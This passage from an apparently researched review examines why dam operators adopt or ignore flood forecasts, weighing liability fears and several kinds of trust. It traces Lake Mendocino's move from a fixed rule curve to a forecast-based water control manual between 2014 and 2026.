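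In interviews by Rayner and colleagues, managers expressed a fear of public failure and damaged careers, which they could feel even if no court would award damages. A manager who did report a fear of lawsuits might also overestimate the legal risk, or mention it because it sounds more respectable than a fear of embarrassment. Such a fear could still affect decisions, but we can't determine how much from an interview alone.

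The Brisbane engineers' decisions are evidence against the liability explanation. Their manual told them to use forecasts, and Seqwater's legal protection depended on following it. If they had mainly wanted to avoid a lawsuit, they would probably have paid more attention to forecast rain. It seems more likely that they were reluctant to close bridges and believed the forecasts were too uncertain. They may have misunderstood the manual, but that mistake would explain their decisions better than fear of liability does.

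Fear of negligence claims is a weak explanation for the Corps's long delay in writing forecasts into its manuals, because the Corps has had broad protection from such claims over floods since 1928. Property claims could still have made it cautious, but it approved Lake Mendocino's forecast-based manual in October 2025, six years after a court first held the government liable for the flooding behind Addicks and Barker. One approval doesn't prove that liability had no effect, since the Corps might have acted sooner or allowed more storage without that risk. Fear of negligence claims may matter more for state, local and private owners who lack federal immunity.

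## The case that operators use what they trust

Operators may ignore a forecast because they don't trust it, even when their manual tells them to use it, as seems to have happened at Wivenhoe Dam. But people use "trust" to mean several things, and each kind of distrust needs a different remedy.

An operator may doubt that a forecast is accurate. They may accept the forecast but doubt the software that turns it into a recommended release, because the software assumes every gate works. Or they may doubt the people who supply the forecast, who might not understand the operator's duties or might want the extra water for themselves. A good record of past forecasts would address only the first of these doubts.

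### Trust in a forecast's accuracy

The Colorado Basin River Forecast Center, one of the National Weather Service's 13 river forecast centers, predicts river flows and seasonal runoff. For *The Colorado Basin River Forecast Center and the Decision Making Process*, Klein and Dilling (2015) surveyed current and potential users of the center's forecasts in 2013. They received full or partial replies from 69 of the 142 people they contacted, and interviewed 11 of them by telephone in 2014.

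Only 37 people answered the question about what limited their use of the forecasts. The most common answer, from 41 per cent, was that they found it hard to judge the forecasts' quality. About half as many, 22 per cent, mentioned inaccuracy. Nineteen per cent mentioned their own organisation's operating procedures, and one person mentioned legal constraints.

The interviews also suggest that users could not tell how good the forecasts were. Several interviewees had no level of skill in mind beyond "the more accurate the better". One suggested that forecasts should come within 5 to 10 per cent every year, but admitted this was not very realistic. These interviewees cared more that the center explained the uncertainty, so they could explain it to their customers. One interviewee did have a specific complaint. Their organisation had stopped relying on the center's average forecast after problems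 at its small reservoir, and now made its own estimates from snow measurements.

The center helped design the survey, and its head encouraged users to take part. Many people on the mailing list had attended the center's meetings, so the results probably overstate how widely water managers use its forecasts. We also can't infer much about flood operators from the low figure for legal constraints, because the respondents included forecasters, emergency managers and others who don't run dams.

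*River Forecast Application for Water Management* (Werner, Averyt and Owen, 2013) tested how people used a forecast instead of asking what they thought of it. Fifty-one people at three workshops in 2011 managed an imaginary reservoir from March to July. Each month they saw a range of possible inflows, planned releases of between 15,000 and 60,000 acre-feet a month, and then learned how much water had arrived. Whoever finished with the fullest reservoir without letting it overflow won a small prize.

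The forecasts and inflows came from Lake Granby in Colorado. Thirty-five participants had the data for 2010, when a cool, wet May led to runoff near the top of the forecast range. Thirty of them let the reservoir overflow. The reservoir had 40,000 acre-feet of empty space at the start, and 120,000 flowed in during June. Since nobody could release more than 60,000 in a month, participants needed at least 60,000 acre-feet of space by the beginning of June. Most had planned for an inflow near the middle of the forecast range, or slightly above it, and waited to see what happened. When the high runoff became obvious in May, it was too late for most to make enough room.

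The other 16 participants had the data for 2007, when the spring was dry, and none of their reservoirs overflowed. But this was partly luck, because most of their initial plans would have caused an overflow if the middle forecast had been right.

These participants didn't reject the forecasts, but many followed the middle value and gave too little weight to the upper end of the range, which is a problem of interpretation more than of trust. The prize may also have encouraged them to take risks, since if their reservoir overflowed, they lost only their chance of winning, while a real operator has far more to lose. Participants chose to attend the workshops, and one workshop attracted mostly forecasters, so the results may not apply to reservoir operators in general. Werner and colleagues recommend software that helps operators manage the risk across the whole forecast range. Denver Water had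 already built a tool that compared every prediction in an ensemble with the utility's operating limits.

### Decisions with and without stated probabilities

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) analyses the answers of 98 players in a game run at a scientific conference in 2012. Each player started with 30,000 tokens and decided whether to open a gate that would divert a river away from a town. Opening the gate cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers. If the river rose above 3.9 metres while the gate was closed, the player paid a fine of 7,000 tokens. Under the cost-loss rule, a player should open the gate when the chance of a flood is above 2,000 ÷ 7,000, or about 29 per cent.

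Players made six decisions with the expected river level, its margin of error and the probability of a flood in front of them. They then faced the same six forecasts in a different order, without the probabilities. Four of these forecasts also came without a margin of error:

| Expected river level | Chance of flood | Opened the gate when they saw the chance | Opened the gate when they saw only the level | Did it flood? |
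|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 m | 10% | 6% | 83% | No |
| 3.71 m | 13% | 7% | 62% | No |
| 3.58 m | 20% | 24% | 12% | Yes |
| 3.52 m | 24% | 44% | 10% | No |

In these four cases, the chance of a flood was higher when the expected level was lower, because the lower forecasts were more uncertain. Players who saw only the level therefore tended to open the gate when the danger was smallest. When players saw the probabilities, the majority's choice matched the cost-loss rule in all six cases, including two where the chance of a flood was around 50 per cent. The majority's choices cost 11,000 tokens with the probabilities and 15,000 without them. Of the 98 players, 72 finished the second game with less money than the first, and 14 with more.

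The order of the games probably accounts for some of this difference. Everyone played the game with probabilities first, and the second game began with a flood that caught 88 per cent of players with the gate closed. Most of them opened it at the next decision, the 3.81-metre forecast in the table. They may have been reacting to the fine they had just paid as well as to the missing probability. The players were mostly researchers and forecasting professionals, and no real town was at risk.

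The game also gave players little reason to doubt the probabilities, whereas a real operator has to decide whether to believe a stated 10 per cent chance. In *How Does Seasonal Forecast Performance Influence Decision-Making?*, 367 participants, again mostly professionals such as researchers, forecasters and consultants, managed a reservoir using forecasts of varying quality. Only some of the forecasts gave trustworthy probabilities, and some gave a much narrower range of outcomes than others. In the second round, players could pay for forecasts that were consistently good on both counts. These led to better decisions and let players move away from purely cautious strategies.

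Arnal, Ramos and colleagues (2016), in *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast*, also let players buy a forecast. How much the players valued it depended partly on how good they thought their forecasts were, and on how they linked that quality to their own success as decision-makers.

These games suggest that people make better use of forecasts when they can see how certain the forecasts are. Colorado Basin users had trouble judging forecast quality, which may also help explain why managers' ratings of reliability did not predict use in the earlier survey of community water systems.

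### Trust that a tool fits the operator's work

Even with an accurate forecast, operators still have to decide how much water to release. Researchers have spent decades developing optimisation software, which searches for the best releases given a set of goals and limits. Simulation software only calculates what would happen under a release plan the user proposes.

Pianosi, Dobson and Wagener (2020), in *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice*, asked water companies in England and Wales which tools they used to operate their reservoirs. Ten companies, which held 88 per cent of the region's water supply storage, took part. All had rule curves but mostly used them informally, and they relied heavily on expert judgement. Most also used simulation software. Only two said they used optimisation software in real time, and the researchers suspect that both meant software for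 deciding which source should supply which area, not how much water to release over time.

The companies' main reservation about simulation software was that it wasn't realistic enough. Optimisation depends on the same kind of model but gives managers less room to correct for its flaws. A manager who knows that a pump often fails can allow for this when reading a simulation, whereas optimisation software may produce a plan that depends on the pump working. One consultant called optimised results "inherently optimistic" for this reason. Another reported that water companies either followed the consultant's rule curves rigidly or ignored them, although the consultant wanted them to combine the curves with their wider knowledge of the system.

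This explanation is partly the researchers' interpretation, and the journal published *Use of Reservoir Operation Optimization Methods in Practice* as a forum article, a category for opinion pieces based on fact. When the researchers asked directly about the limited use of optimisation, no single reason stood out, and about half the companies said they were evaluating it or had started to use it. The pilot interviews suggested that some managers weren't clear what it was for. One respondent said optimisation would suit their company "if regulators approve of the methods and lots of other water companies use them", which sounds more like a wish for protection from blame than a doubt about realism.

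Pianosi and colleagues also question whether more realism would improve decisions. A few inputs usually determine the summary figures that managers rely on, so adding every faulty pump to a model might barely change those figures. But if operators reject a model because it leaves out a faulty pump, adding that pump could make them more willing to use the model.

The gap between models and practice is more specific in southern Alberta. *Reservoir Management for Sustainable Irrigation in Alberta* (Jean, 2015) describes interviews with managers from eight irrigation districts, which supply water to farms and together control about 99 per cent of the storage in the region's 13 districts. *Water Managers' Perspectives On Reservoir Operations For Sustainable Irrigation In Alberta* (Jean and Davies, 2015) gives the number of managers interviewed as twelve.

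The managers said that they shared shortages in practice, although computer models of the basin gave water to the holders of the oldest licences first, as the law allows. The head of one district said that nobody had ever claimed priority in the Bow River basin. In theory, holding back some water before a drought becomes severe can also soften it. The managers instead announced a ration before the growing season. It was normally 17 to 24 inches of water over a farm's irrigated land, but could fall to 7 inches in a dry year. Knowing the ration, farmers could plant crops that needed less water or save their share for the most valuable ones. Once the season began, the districts met each day's demand and, in one manager's words, would "never sacrifice today for tomorrow". A model that leaves out the ration will overestimate how much water farmers want in a drought.

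The same managers used forecasts that fitted their routine. They checked the coming week's weather when planning releases, and they used the province's water supply forecast, which draws on snow measurements, to decide whether to ration water. This resembles the attempt in South Carolina to turn seasonal forecasts into the probability of reaching an official drought trigger.

The interviews show that the models differed from practice, but not that this is why managers didn't use them. A model that fits practice poorly also doesn't always need to change. In 2000, one district let farmers use as much water as they wanted while the river was low. Its reservoirs were unusually low by winter, which made the drought of 2001 worse. Better planning across the two years might have helped, even if it had conflicted with the district's usual approach.

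*Towards best water management policies* (Jean and Davies, 2016) recommends models that plan over several time steps and suggest releases for different levels of risk. Alberta Innovates (2024), a provincial research agency, describes a later project in which Davies partnered with the provincial government to improve rule curves with this method. This partnership gives the researchers a chance to include the constraints that earlier models missed, but operators may still not adopt the results.

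Researchers can also build operators' preferences into the software. In *Balancing operator's risk averseness in model predictive control*, Koo, Abraham and colleagues (2025) draw on the first author's experience of reservoir operation to argue that operators want to move the spillway gates as rarely as possible, keep to the release schedule they have already announced, and stay some way below the maximum flood level. Many optimisation methods ignore these aims and can recommend opening and closing the gates repeatedly. The researchers wrote each aim as a mathematical penalty whose weight changes during a flood. In simulations of past floods at Daecheong, a large reservoir in South Korea, this performed better than using fixed weights. The simulations did not test whether operators would trust the new recommendations more.

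### Trust in the people who supply it

The Colorado Basin interviewees praised the forecast center's staff as well as its forecasts. They said staff answered questions about how the models had performed and would develop a new product if a user needed one. One interviewee found the website too much trouble to search and asked staff which forecast to use. For that user, trust in the forecast depended partly on trust in the person who recommended it.

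At Lake Mendocino, partners who faced very different risks also had to trust each other. To study how the partners worked together, Galaitsi and colleagues interviewed 17 project leaders in autumn 2020, for between 20 minutes and an hour each. They began with speakers at a project workshop, then asked each interviewee who else had been important.

The researchers hand-coded the transcripts, labelling themes line by line, and found 16. The most frequent was knowledge of collaborators' concerns and constraints, which 11 people mentioned a total of 29 times. Social attachment to collaborators came up 21 times and feeling comfortable with them 18 times. The researchers had expected attachment to the lake itself to matter, but it came up much less often. Most interviewees were not local.

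The researchers then checked these themes with topic modelling, in which a program finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The groups broadly matched the main themes, but the researchers had to decide what each group meant. For example, they matched one containing "Corps", "water" and "risk" to knowledge of other people's constraints. The topic modelling therefore gives some support to the hand coding but isn't a fully independent check.

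Galaitsi and colleagues conclude that trust and a sense of belonging helped the project succeed. The interviews support this less directly than they support the importance of knowing each other's constraints. Trust itself was not one of the 16 themes. The evidence for it came partly from software that sorts words by the emotions they suggest, and partly from the researchers' reading of what people said. Nobody mentioned belonging by name, so the researchers inferred it from comments about respect and friendship.

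Some of those comments show how good relationships could help with the other obstacles to using forecasts. One interviewee had come to understand why the Corps made its decisions. Another had spoken up for a partner that was worried about liability if it shut off the water. People who know which limits are fixed can stop arguing about them and look for a plan that works within them.

The study covers only one project, which succeeded. Other projects may have had partners who trusted each other just as much and still failed. The interviewees already knew the project had gone well when they described their relationships, which could have made their memories more favourable. Most were senior leaders, so their views may differ from those of the staff who set daily releases. Six of the seven researchers worked for the Corps, whose forecast programme also paid for the study.

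### Does trust lead to adoption or follow it?

Galaitsi and colleagues acknowledge that good feelings may have been a result of the project's success as well as a cause. One interviewee recalled that the Corps was at first "very hesitant, and suspicious". By the time of the interviews, the Corps had approved major deviations at the lake for at least two water years, and the extra water had been available in dry months. The partners may have come to trust each other because the forecasts worked, or because the Corps had permission to try them.

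Agencies can also use methods they don't trust. In *Industry views on water resources planning methods*, planners, regulators and consultants in England and Wales broadly agreed that the methods then in use for assessing water supplies were fallible, often highly subjective and not transparent enough. In the Colorado Basin survey, 36 per cent of respondents were required by law or policy to use the center's forecasts. Klein and Dilling found that managers without such a requirement used them too, because ignoring them would be hard to justify if a decision turned out badly. Once a forecast becomes standard, rules and fear of blame can keep it in use even if operators don't trust it.

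To find out whether trust causes adoption, researchers would have to measure it before the rules change and before anyone knows the results. They could take several dozen dams with similarly skilful forecasts and choose at random which ones receive permission to act on them first. Within each group, they could also choose at random which operators spend a season reviewing past storms and the dam's constraints with forecasters. They would then record how often operators acted on the forecasts and ask regularly how much they trusted them. The competing explanations predict different results:

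- **Trust causes adoption:** among dams with permission, operators who worked with the forecasters act on forecasts more often, starting in the first season.
- **Rules cause adoption:** operators begin to act on forecasts when they receive permission, whether or not they worked with the forecasters, and their trust grows afterwards.
- **Good results create trust:** trust rises at dams where the first season happens to go well and falls where it goes badly, even though the forecasts are equally skilful.

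More than one of these could be true. Permission might be necessary, for example, while trust determines how much operators use it.

Few agencies would let researchers decide at random which dams get new rules, so a more practical study could survey operators at every dam whose manual the Corps plans to revise under the 2024 Act, then follow them for several years after the revision. It would need to include dams where the plan stalled or operators ignored the new rule, because a study of successes alone can't show whether trust affected the outcome.

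## How Lake Mendocino moved from a fixed rule to a forecast-based one

The Corps gradually allowed operators at Lake Mendocino to act on forecasts. It let them keep a small amount of extra water in the winter of 2017–18, doubled the amount a year later, and wrote the larger amount into the dam's manual in 2025. Because engineers tested several possible rules along the way, there is an unusually full record of how an agency came to accept forecasts in a written rule. But the record covers only one dam, in a region with unusually good rainfall forecasts.

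### From a committee to a first trial

After the December 2012 release and the drought that followed, officials and scientists formed a steering committee in 2014, on their own initiative, to find out whether using forecasts could save some of the lake's water. According to Jasperse and colleagues, the members came from Sonoma Water, CW3E, three Corps offices, the National Weather Service, the federal fisheries service and other agencies. They signed an agreement setting out each member's role and met in person every three months.

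Morrow (2016), a Corps officer, told a conference in April 2016 that the study was not affecting water levels and would involve only modelling and analysis "for the next few years". In its 2017 preliminary assessment, the committee concluded from simulations that using forecasts could increase the water supply without weakening flood protection, but it did not yet recommend a particular rule.

In November 2017 the committee asked the Corps for a major deviation. The Corps's regional division treats a deviation as minor if it changes the lake's level by no more than 2 feet or its storage by no more than 5 per cent of capacity, which is 5,825 acre-feet at Lake Mendocino. A larger change is a major deviation and requires a risk assessment and some environmental review. The committee wanted to start that winter, but the Corps took exactly a year to approve the request. Meanwhile, operators worked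 under a minor deviation that did not formally involve the new forecasting tools.

The local water supplier would normally have made the request. Jasperse and colleagues think this may have been the first time a group of agencies did so instead. Corps officials sat on the committee, so the request came partly from inside the organisation that had to approve it.

Corps policy also discourages repeated major deviations unless the people involved are working towards a new manual. When the Corps announced the first major deviation, it said one of the goals was to support a new manual, DVIDS reported. The table below shows how the permission developed. A water year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year in which it ends.

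| Water year | Permission | Extra midwinter storage (acre-feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Minor deviation | 5,825 |
| 2019 | Major deviation | 11,650 |
| 2020 | Major deviation, with permission to draw the lake below the old curve before a storm | 11,650 |
| 2021 to 2025 | Further major deviations | 11,650 |
| 2026 onwards | New manual | 11,650 |

Seven winters of experience led to permanent permission to store extra water, but the amount allowed did not grow after the first major deviation.

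### Counting the forecasts that overfill the lake

For the preliminary assessment, Sonoma Water developed a method called Ensemble Forecast Operations, which turns an ensemble forecast into a recommended release. It works as follows:

1. Take the latest 15-day ensemble forecast of inflow. Add each member's inflow to the water already in the lake, as if the dam released nothing.
2. For each day, count the members in which the lake holds more than 111,000 acre-feet, the summer limit.
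3. Compare that count with the share of members allowed to exceed the limit on that day. Engineers set these shares in advance and call them the risk curve.
4. If too many members exceed the limit on any day, find the release that brings the count down to the allowed share.
5. Reduce the release if it would break another rule, such as the limit on the river's flow at Hopland, the first town downstream with such a limit.
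6. Repeat the calculation when the next forecast arrives.

Suppose that an ensemble has 40 members and that 8 of them, or 20 per cent, exceed 111,000 acre-feet on day 5. If the risk curve allows 10 per cent on that day, 4 members may stay above the limit. The fifth-highest member must therefore come down to it. If that member peaks at 114,000 acre-feet, the dam has to release 3,000 acre-feet within five days:

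3,000 acre-feet ÷ 5 days = 600 acre-feet a day, or about 300 cubic feet per second

The other days need the same check. Suppose the risk curve allows 25 per cent, or 10 members, on day 10, and the eleventh-highest member reaches 115,000 acre-feet by then. Removing 4,000 acre-feet in ten days requires about 200 cubic feet per second, so the release of 300 satisfies both limits. If the next day's forecast shows only three members above the limit, the operator can stop releasing.

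With this method, the agencies decide how much risk to accept when they draw the risk curve, before any storm is forecast, so the operator doesn't have to decide each morning whether to trust a storm forecast. Allowing 10 per cent of members to exceed the limit on day 5 does not mean accepting a 10 per cent chance of a flood, because the limit lies below the spillway and operators can release more water if the forecast gets worse.

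However, the count is accurate only if the ensemble is reliable. Jasperse and colleagues checked the hindcasts for December to March and found that actual inflow was too often near or above the top of the predicted range in forecasts one to six days ahead, so the members were generally too low. The largest forecasts, which cause most pre-releases, were more reliable, especially from four days ahead. In the example above, if the fifth-highest member should have been 2,000 acre-feet higher, the correct release would have been about 500 cubic feet per second instead of 300.

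The committee considered three versions of the method. The full version has no rule curve, so the lake can fill well into the old flood pool at any time of year if the forecast allows. The second version, the Hybrid, caps midwinter storage at 80,050 acre-feet, which is 11,650 more than the old winter limit. Operators must release any water above the cap as quickly as is feasible. The Modified Hybrid has the same midwinter cap but lets operators begin the spring refill on 15 February instead of 1 March.

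### Two winters at the real lake

The major deviations for 2019 and 2020 used the capped version. The Corps's San Francisco District still decided every release from the flood pool and did not have to follow the tool's recommendations. On a shared website, its staff could build a release schedule starting from the release required by the old manual, the one recommended by the ensemble method, or one they entered themselves. A computer model checked the schedule against the dam's physical and regulatory limits and showed how it would affect the lake and the river downstream. Only the district could send the chosen schedule to the River Forecast Center, which used it to predict flows below the dam.

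The team also ran what it called virtual operations, using a second website to simulate the lake under the old manual and under all three versions of the ensemble method. Each simulated lake began the water year with the same storage and received the same daily forecasts, but its later level depended on its own releases. Officials could therefore watch the full version respond to that winter's weather without risking a real flood. The simulations followed each rule exactly, so they could not show how staff would have used their discretion.

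The winter of 2018–19 was wet. Operators kept the lake above the old curve for much of the season and drew it down before storms in January and February. By mid-March they had nearly 10,000 acre-feet more than the old rule would have left. They then released water faster, and the lake met the old curve around 6 April, so the deviation left no extra water at the end of the season. UC San Diego's *New Forecast-Informed Decision-Making Tool Implemented at Northern California Reservoir* credits the method with increasing storage in both trial years, but in 2019 it did so for only part of the winter. Jasperse and colleagues make a similar claim in one of their summaries, but their detailed account contradicts it.

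The most important event of that winter was a forecasting failure in late February. Forecasters did not predict that an atmospheric river would stall over the Russian River basin, and operators had less warning than they expected. They still managed the lake safely, but they learned to judge a forecast by whether it gave them time to return the lake to the old curve before the storm arrived.

The storm also affected what the Corps would allow next. The team's simulations had shown that starting the spring refill on 15 February was the most effective way to end the winter with more water. The district was reluctant to include that date in the 2020 request because forecasters had underestimated the February flood and the change might have required further environmental review. Either fear of blame or a reasonable concern about the forecasts could explain the district's caution.

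Jasperse and Ralph (2019), in *Water Year (WY) 2020 Deviation Request Lake Mendocino*, therefore asked for almost the same permission as before. They described the first deviation as a success, by which they must have meant safe operation and experience, since it had not left any extra water. They added only one request, that the Corps be allowed to draw the lake below the old curve when the tools strongly indicated that a storm would need the space. Sonoma Water had to agree first, because the water would come from its supply pool, so each agency controlled the risk to its own part of the lake.

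The next winter suited the method much better. All three of the season's atmospheric rivers arrived before mid-December, and no rain fell in February. Because the forecasts of dry weather were good, operators could keep the early water. By the end of winter the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet more than it would have under the old rule, an increase of 19 per cent. About 5,000 acre-feet reached the lake in February through the hydroelectric project on the Eel River, and the old rule would have made operators release it.

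The 19 per cent figure compares the real lake with a simulation in which operators always followed the old curve. Real operators had sometimes kept the lake above the curve in spring, so the true gain may have been a little smaller. The trial also provides little evidence about rare floods, because it covered only two winters.

### A simpler rule with three curves

The Corps developed its own alternative to the ensemble method. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Final Viability Assessment of the Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations at Lake Mendocino* (2020) describes a rule that needs only a forecast of the total inflow over the next five days. In winter, that number determines which of three curves the operator follows:

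| Forecast inflow over five days | Curve to follow |
|---|---|
| Up to 15,000 acre-feet | 11,000 acre-feet above the old curve |
| 15,000 to 20,000 acre-feet | The old curve |
| Over 20,000 acre-feet | 10,000 acre-feet below the old curve |

If forecasts on three successive days were 15,100, 14,900 and 15,200 acre-feet, an operator following this table alone would release water, then keep it, then release it again. To prevent this, the engineers added a buffer of 3,000 acre-feet. After moving down to the old curve, the operator can return to the upper one only when the forecast falls below 12,000 acre-feet. To return from the lowest curve to the old one, the forecast must fall below 17,000.

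The engineers illustrated the rule with a simulation of the storms of December 2005. On 23 December the forecast was 9,754 acre-feet, so the lake stayed on the upper curve. The next day the forecast rose to 18,128, and the operator began releasing water to lower the lake towards the old curve. On 26 December it reached 23,362, so the target became the lowest curve, although the lake never got down that far. The forecast fell to 15,046 on 1 January, so the lake could return to the old curve. On 4 January it fell to 5,506, and the operator could store the extra water again.

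The triggers are a compromise between responding to false alarms and leaving too little room for a storm. The flood pool shrinks in spring, so the triggers shrink too, to 42 per cent of the space between the upper curve and the spillway. The engineers also halved the buffer at the start of spring, because the last storm of the season may be the operator's last chance to recover released water.

A second part of the rule limits how fast the dam can release water. The river at Hopland can carry about 8,000 cubic feet per second before it overflows, and the river's West Fork and local streams use some of that capacity. The operator normally aims for 6,800, to allow for errors in the forecast of local runoff. If the West Fork is carrying 2,000 and the local streams are expected to add 1,800, that leaves 3,000 for the dam. While the West Fork is rising, the operator may release only 75 per cent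 of this, or 2,250.

When the five-day inflow forecast exceeds 25,000 acre-feet, the operator aims for a flow of 7,600 cubic feet per second at Hopland and may use all of the remaining capacity there. With the same flows, the dam could release 3,800 cubic feet per second. This makes more room in the lake before a very large storm, at a slightly greater risk to Hopland.

This rule is easier to check than the ensemble method, since an inspector needs only one forecast number to know which curve applied. But it is also cruder, because the operator can keep all the extra water if the forecast is 14,900 acre-feet but must start releasing all of it if the forecast is 15,100. Under the ensemble method, such a small difference would normally change the release only slightly.

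### Testing the rules on past and imagined floods

The committee's final assessment, in 2020, compared the three ensemble versions and the three-curve rule with the old manual. Engineers simulated the lake from 1985 to 2017 using hindcasts. They also created eight extreme floods by enlarging four storms (1986, March 1995, 1997 and 2006) to the sizes expected once in 200 and once in 500 years. They compared the results using 16 measures, which covered flood damage, spillway flow, water supply, river flows for fish, hydropower, campground access and how often staff had to adjust the gates.

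The main measure of water supply was storage on 10 May, when the full summer limit takes effect. All four forecast-based rules raised the median:

| Rule | Change in median 10 May storage | Expected flood damage a year | Change in spillway flow in a 100-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old manual | – | $15.23 million | – |
| Full ensemble | +27% | $15.13 million | −61% |
| Capped ensemble | +15% | $14.94 million | −79% |
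| Capped ensemble with early refill | +20% | $14.92 million | −80% |
| Three curves | +18% | $15.20 million | −61% |

Total flood damage hardly changed, but this is weak evidence that the rules are safe. About three quarters of the expected damage occurs around Guerneville, where most of the floodwater comes from land that neither dam controls, so even a poor rule at Lake Mendocino might have had little effect on the total. The reduction in spillway flow is better evidence because it depends directly on how the lake is run. It also shows the benefit of the cap, since the full ensemble version can leave more water in the lake when a storm begins.

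Expected damage rose slightly in a few places. Around Cloverdale, it rose from $703,000 to $719,300 a year under the full ensemble version, and by less than 1 per cent under the others. Along Dry Creek, it rose from about $2,600 to $2,700 under all four rules. Property owners in these places would not share in the savings elsewhere on the river.

Some of the other results were less predictable. The three-curve rule was the simplest on paper but would have made more work at the dam, because it required the most gate changes. The full ensemble version required the fewest, but it reduced hydropower by 13 per cent, while the other three rules increased it by about 4 per cent. Under all four rules, the road to a lakeside campground would have flooded more often. The team learned that this mattered locally only after operating the lake through a full season.

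The February 2019 flood made the committee more concerned about storms in quick succession, so engineers ran another test in which a large storm in December 2005 preceded the January 2006 storm. The results agreed with the earlier ones.

Engineers tested the rules on the same period they had used to develop them, as in the simulations of small German reservoirs, and the extreme floods were enlarged versions of storms from that period. The results may therefore be too favourable. But the hindcasts relied on a weather model that was less accurate over the first few days than the forecasts the River Forecast Center issues, so the ensemble rules might do better in real use than in the simulations.

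The test of the three-curve rule had another problem, which probably made the rule look safer than it was. There was no long record of five-day deterministic hindcasts, so U.S. Army Corps of Engineers staff built artificial ones from the ensembles. They used the average of the ensemble members if the inflow over the next five days turned out to be below 10,000 acre-feet. If it turned out to be higher, they used a value that only a quarter of the members exceeded. They made this adjustment because real deterministic forecasts had underestimated large floods less than the ensembles had. But it meant that the artificial forecasts rose just when a large storm was coming, based on inflows that a real forecaster couldn't have known in advance.

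### Why the committee did not choose the rule that saved the most water

The full ensemble version stored the most water, but the committee recommended the capped version with early refill. The Corps did not consider a rule without a cap viable, and Jasperse and colleagues write that reservoir operators were not confident enough to use the full version. The committee estimated the total benefits of the capped version with early refill at $9.4 million a year, slightly less than the $9.9 million for the full version.

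The choice also depended on the weight given to each measure. Nine of the 16 measures concerned floods and only one concerned water supply reliability, so a simple average would have favoured flood control. In June 2020, 16 people, half of them committee members, ranked the rules on every measure. The committee then grouped the rankings by purpose and returned to its original aim of improving the water supply, subject to what the Corps could put into practice.

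The committee hoped the cap would be temporary. It proposed that the new manual define a "FIRO space", a part of the reservoir in which forecasts could guide releases. The Corps could enlarge this space once forecasts and operators' confidence had improved enough, ideally without writing another manual. The committee wanted the district's operators to help choose the measures of forecast skill that would trigger an enlargement.

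Operators' confidence therefore influenced the rule, as the trust explanation predicts. But their caution can't be separated from the quality of the forecasts. The operators had recently seen forecasters miss an important feature of a major flood, and a cap limits the harm from such a mistake.

### What the new manual allows

The committee estimated in 2020 that the Corps could finish the manual during water year 2022, but it took about three years longer. Malasavage (2022), in *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) Lake Mendocino WCM Update and Beyond*, called manual updates "expensive, tedious, contentious, linear". Further deviations let operators keep using forecasts during the delay instead of returning to the old rule.

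The manual was complete by 8 October 2025, when the Western States Water Council wrote to congratulate Sonoma Water and the Corps. The agencies held a ceremony two weeks later, according to Sonoma Water's *Officials commemorate revised water control manual for Lake Mendocino* (2025). The Corps had revised the manual in 1986 and 2011, but the flood control schedule had not changed since the dam opened.

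The final rule differed slightly from the committee's recommendation. In its notice of the draft environmental assessment, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers proposed to base the extra storage on the National Weather Service's five-day deterministic forecasts. The Western States Water Council also says the finished manual relies on five-day forecasts. UC San Diego adds that the Corps may use the extra space when forecasts and "advanced decision support tools" indicate it is safe.

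The manual thus seems to combine parts of both approaches. Its 11,650 acre-feet matches the cap in the ensemble method, not the 11,000 in the three-curve rule, but it uses the same five-day deterministic forecast as the three-curve rule. These descriptions all leave the decision to the operator, and none mentions a risk curve or the triggers of 15,000 and 20,000 acre-feet.

Neither the notice nor the announcement of the finished manual explains why the Corps chose deterministic forecasts after the committee had recommended an ensemble rule. Plausible reasons include reservoir managers' heavy reliance on the five-day forecast, which is also the basis of the Weather Service's flood warnings, and the committee's original statement that the dam needed five days' warning. The Corps may also have been unwilling to base its flood decisions on a tool run by the water supplier. The ensemble tool belonged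 to Sonoma Water, which benefits from storing more water, and in 2020 engineers had not yet built the method into the Corps's standard software.

According to the Corps's notice, operators had tried these procedures in the deviations since 2019. But in at least the first two years, the recommended releases came from the ensemble tool. The good results of those years show that experienced staff could operate the lake safely when they had ensemble advice and could use discretion. They are weaker evidence for relying on a single five-day forecast, which gives no warning of a storm on day 7.

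Operators still receive the ensemble advice. Sonoma Water runs the tool every day, uses it to recommend releases, and shares the forecasts with the Corps at least once a day in winter and spring, and more often during large storms. The manual permits the Corps to store the water, and the Corps considers the ensemble advice when making decisions but is not required to follow it.

### Results up to 2026

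Sonoma Water estimates that without the water saved in early 2020, the lake would probably have run dry in October 2021, during the drought that followed. Even with that water, the lake was at only 690 feet above sea level that month, according to Malasavage's slides. *Pool Operations and Application of Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations (FIRO) in 2023* (Malasavage and Lozoff, 2023) gives a level of 716.6 feet on 22 October 2013, during the drought that had led to the programme. The lake was therefore about 27 feet lower in 2021, despite the forecast-based rule. Forecasts can help operators keep the water that arrives, but they can't make up for a lack of rain or for the further cuts in water from the Eel River that began that year.

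UC San Diego reports that the method saved nearly 30,000 acre-feet in Lake Mendocino over the three years before the new manual. Sonoma Water reports that the method increased storage by 20 per cent in water year 2026, the first under the manual, close to the 19 per cent gain of 2020. The 2026 increase is roughly what 45,000 households use.

Sonoma Water also gives larger totals of 26,000 acre-feet for 2025 and 33,000 for 2026, but these include Lake Sonoma, where operators have used forecasts under minor deviations since 2023. The agency says this has raised Lake Sonoma's storage by 8 per cent. If that means 8 per cent of the lake's 245,000 acre-foot supply pool, the gain is almost 20,000 acre-feet, so Lake Sonoma probably accounts for most of the 2026 total. The Corps and Sonoma Water are studying a larger change at Lake Sonoma and hope to update the dam's manual by 2030.

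A successful winter also doesn't guarantee a full lake in autumn, because the level then also depends on how much water enters the lake and how much people and the river need over the summer. In November 2026 the Corps closed both of Lake Mendocino's boat ramps because the water was more than 7 feet lower than a year earlier (*Army Corps closes both Lake Mendocino boat ramps as water drops*, The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The lake can be lower than a year earlier and still hold more than it would have under the old rule, which is the comparison behind the 20 per cent gain.

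There is less evidence on floods. Sonoma Water reports that seven years of deviations did not increase flooding downstream. But the chance of a 100-year flood in any seven-year period is only about 7 per cent, so the record would most likely be the same even if the rule handled such a flood badly. For now, the case that the new rule is safe in an extreme flood rests mainly on the simulations, the cap on extra storage, and the Corps's freedom to release the water whenever it distrusts the forecast.

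## Which explanation fits other dams and countries

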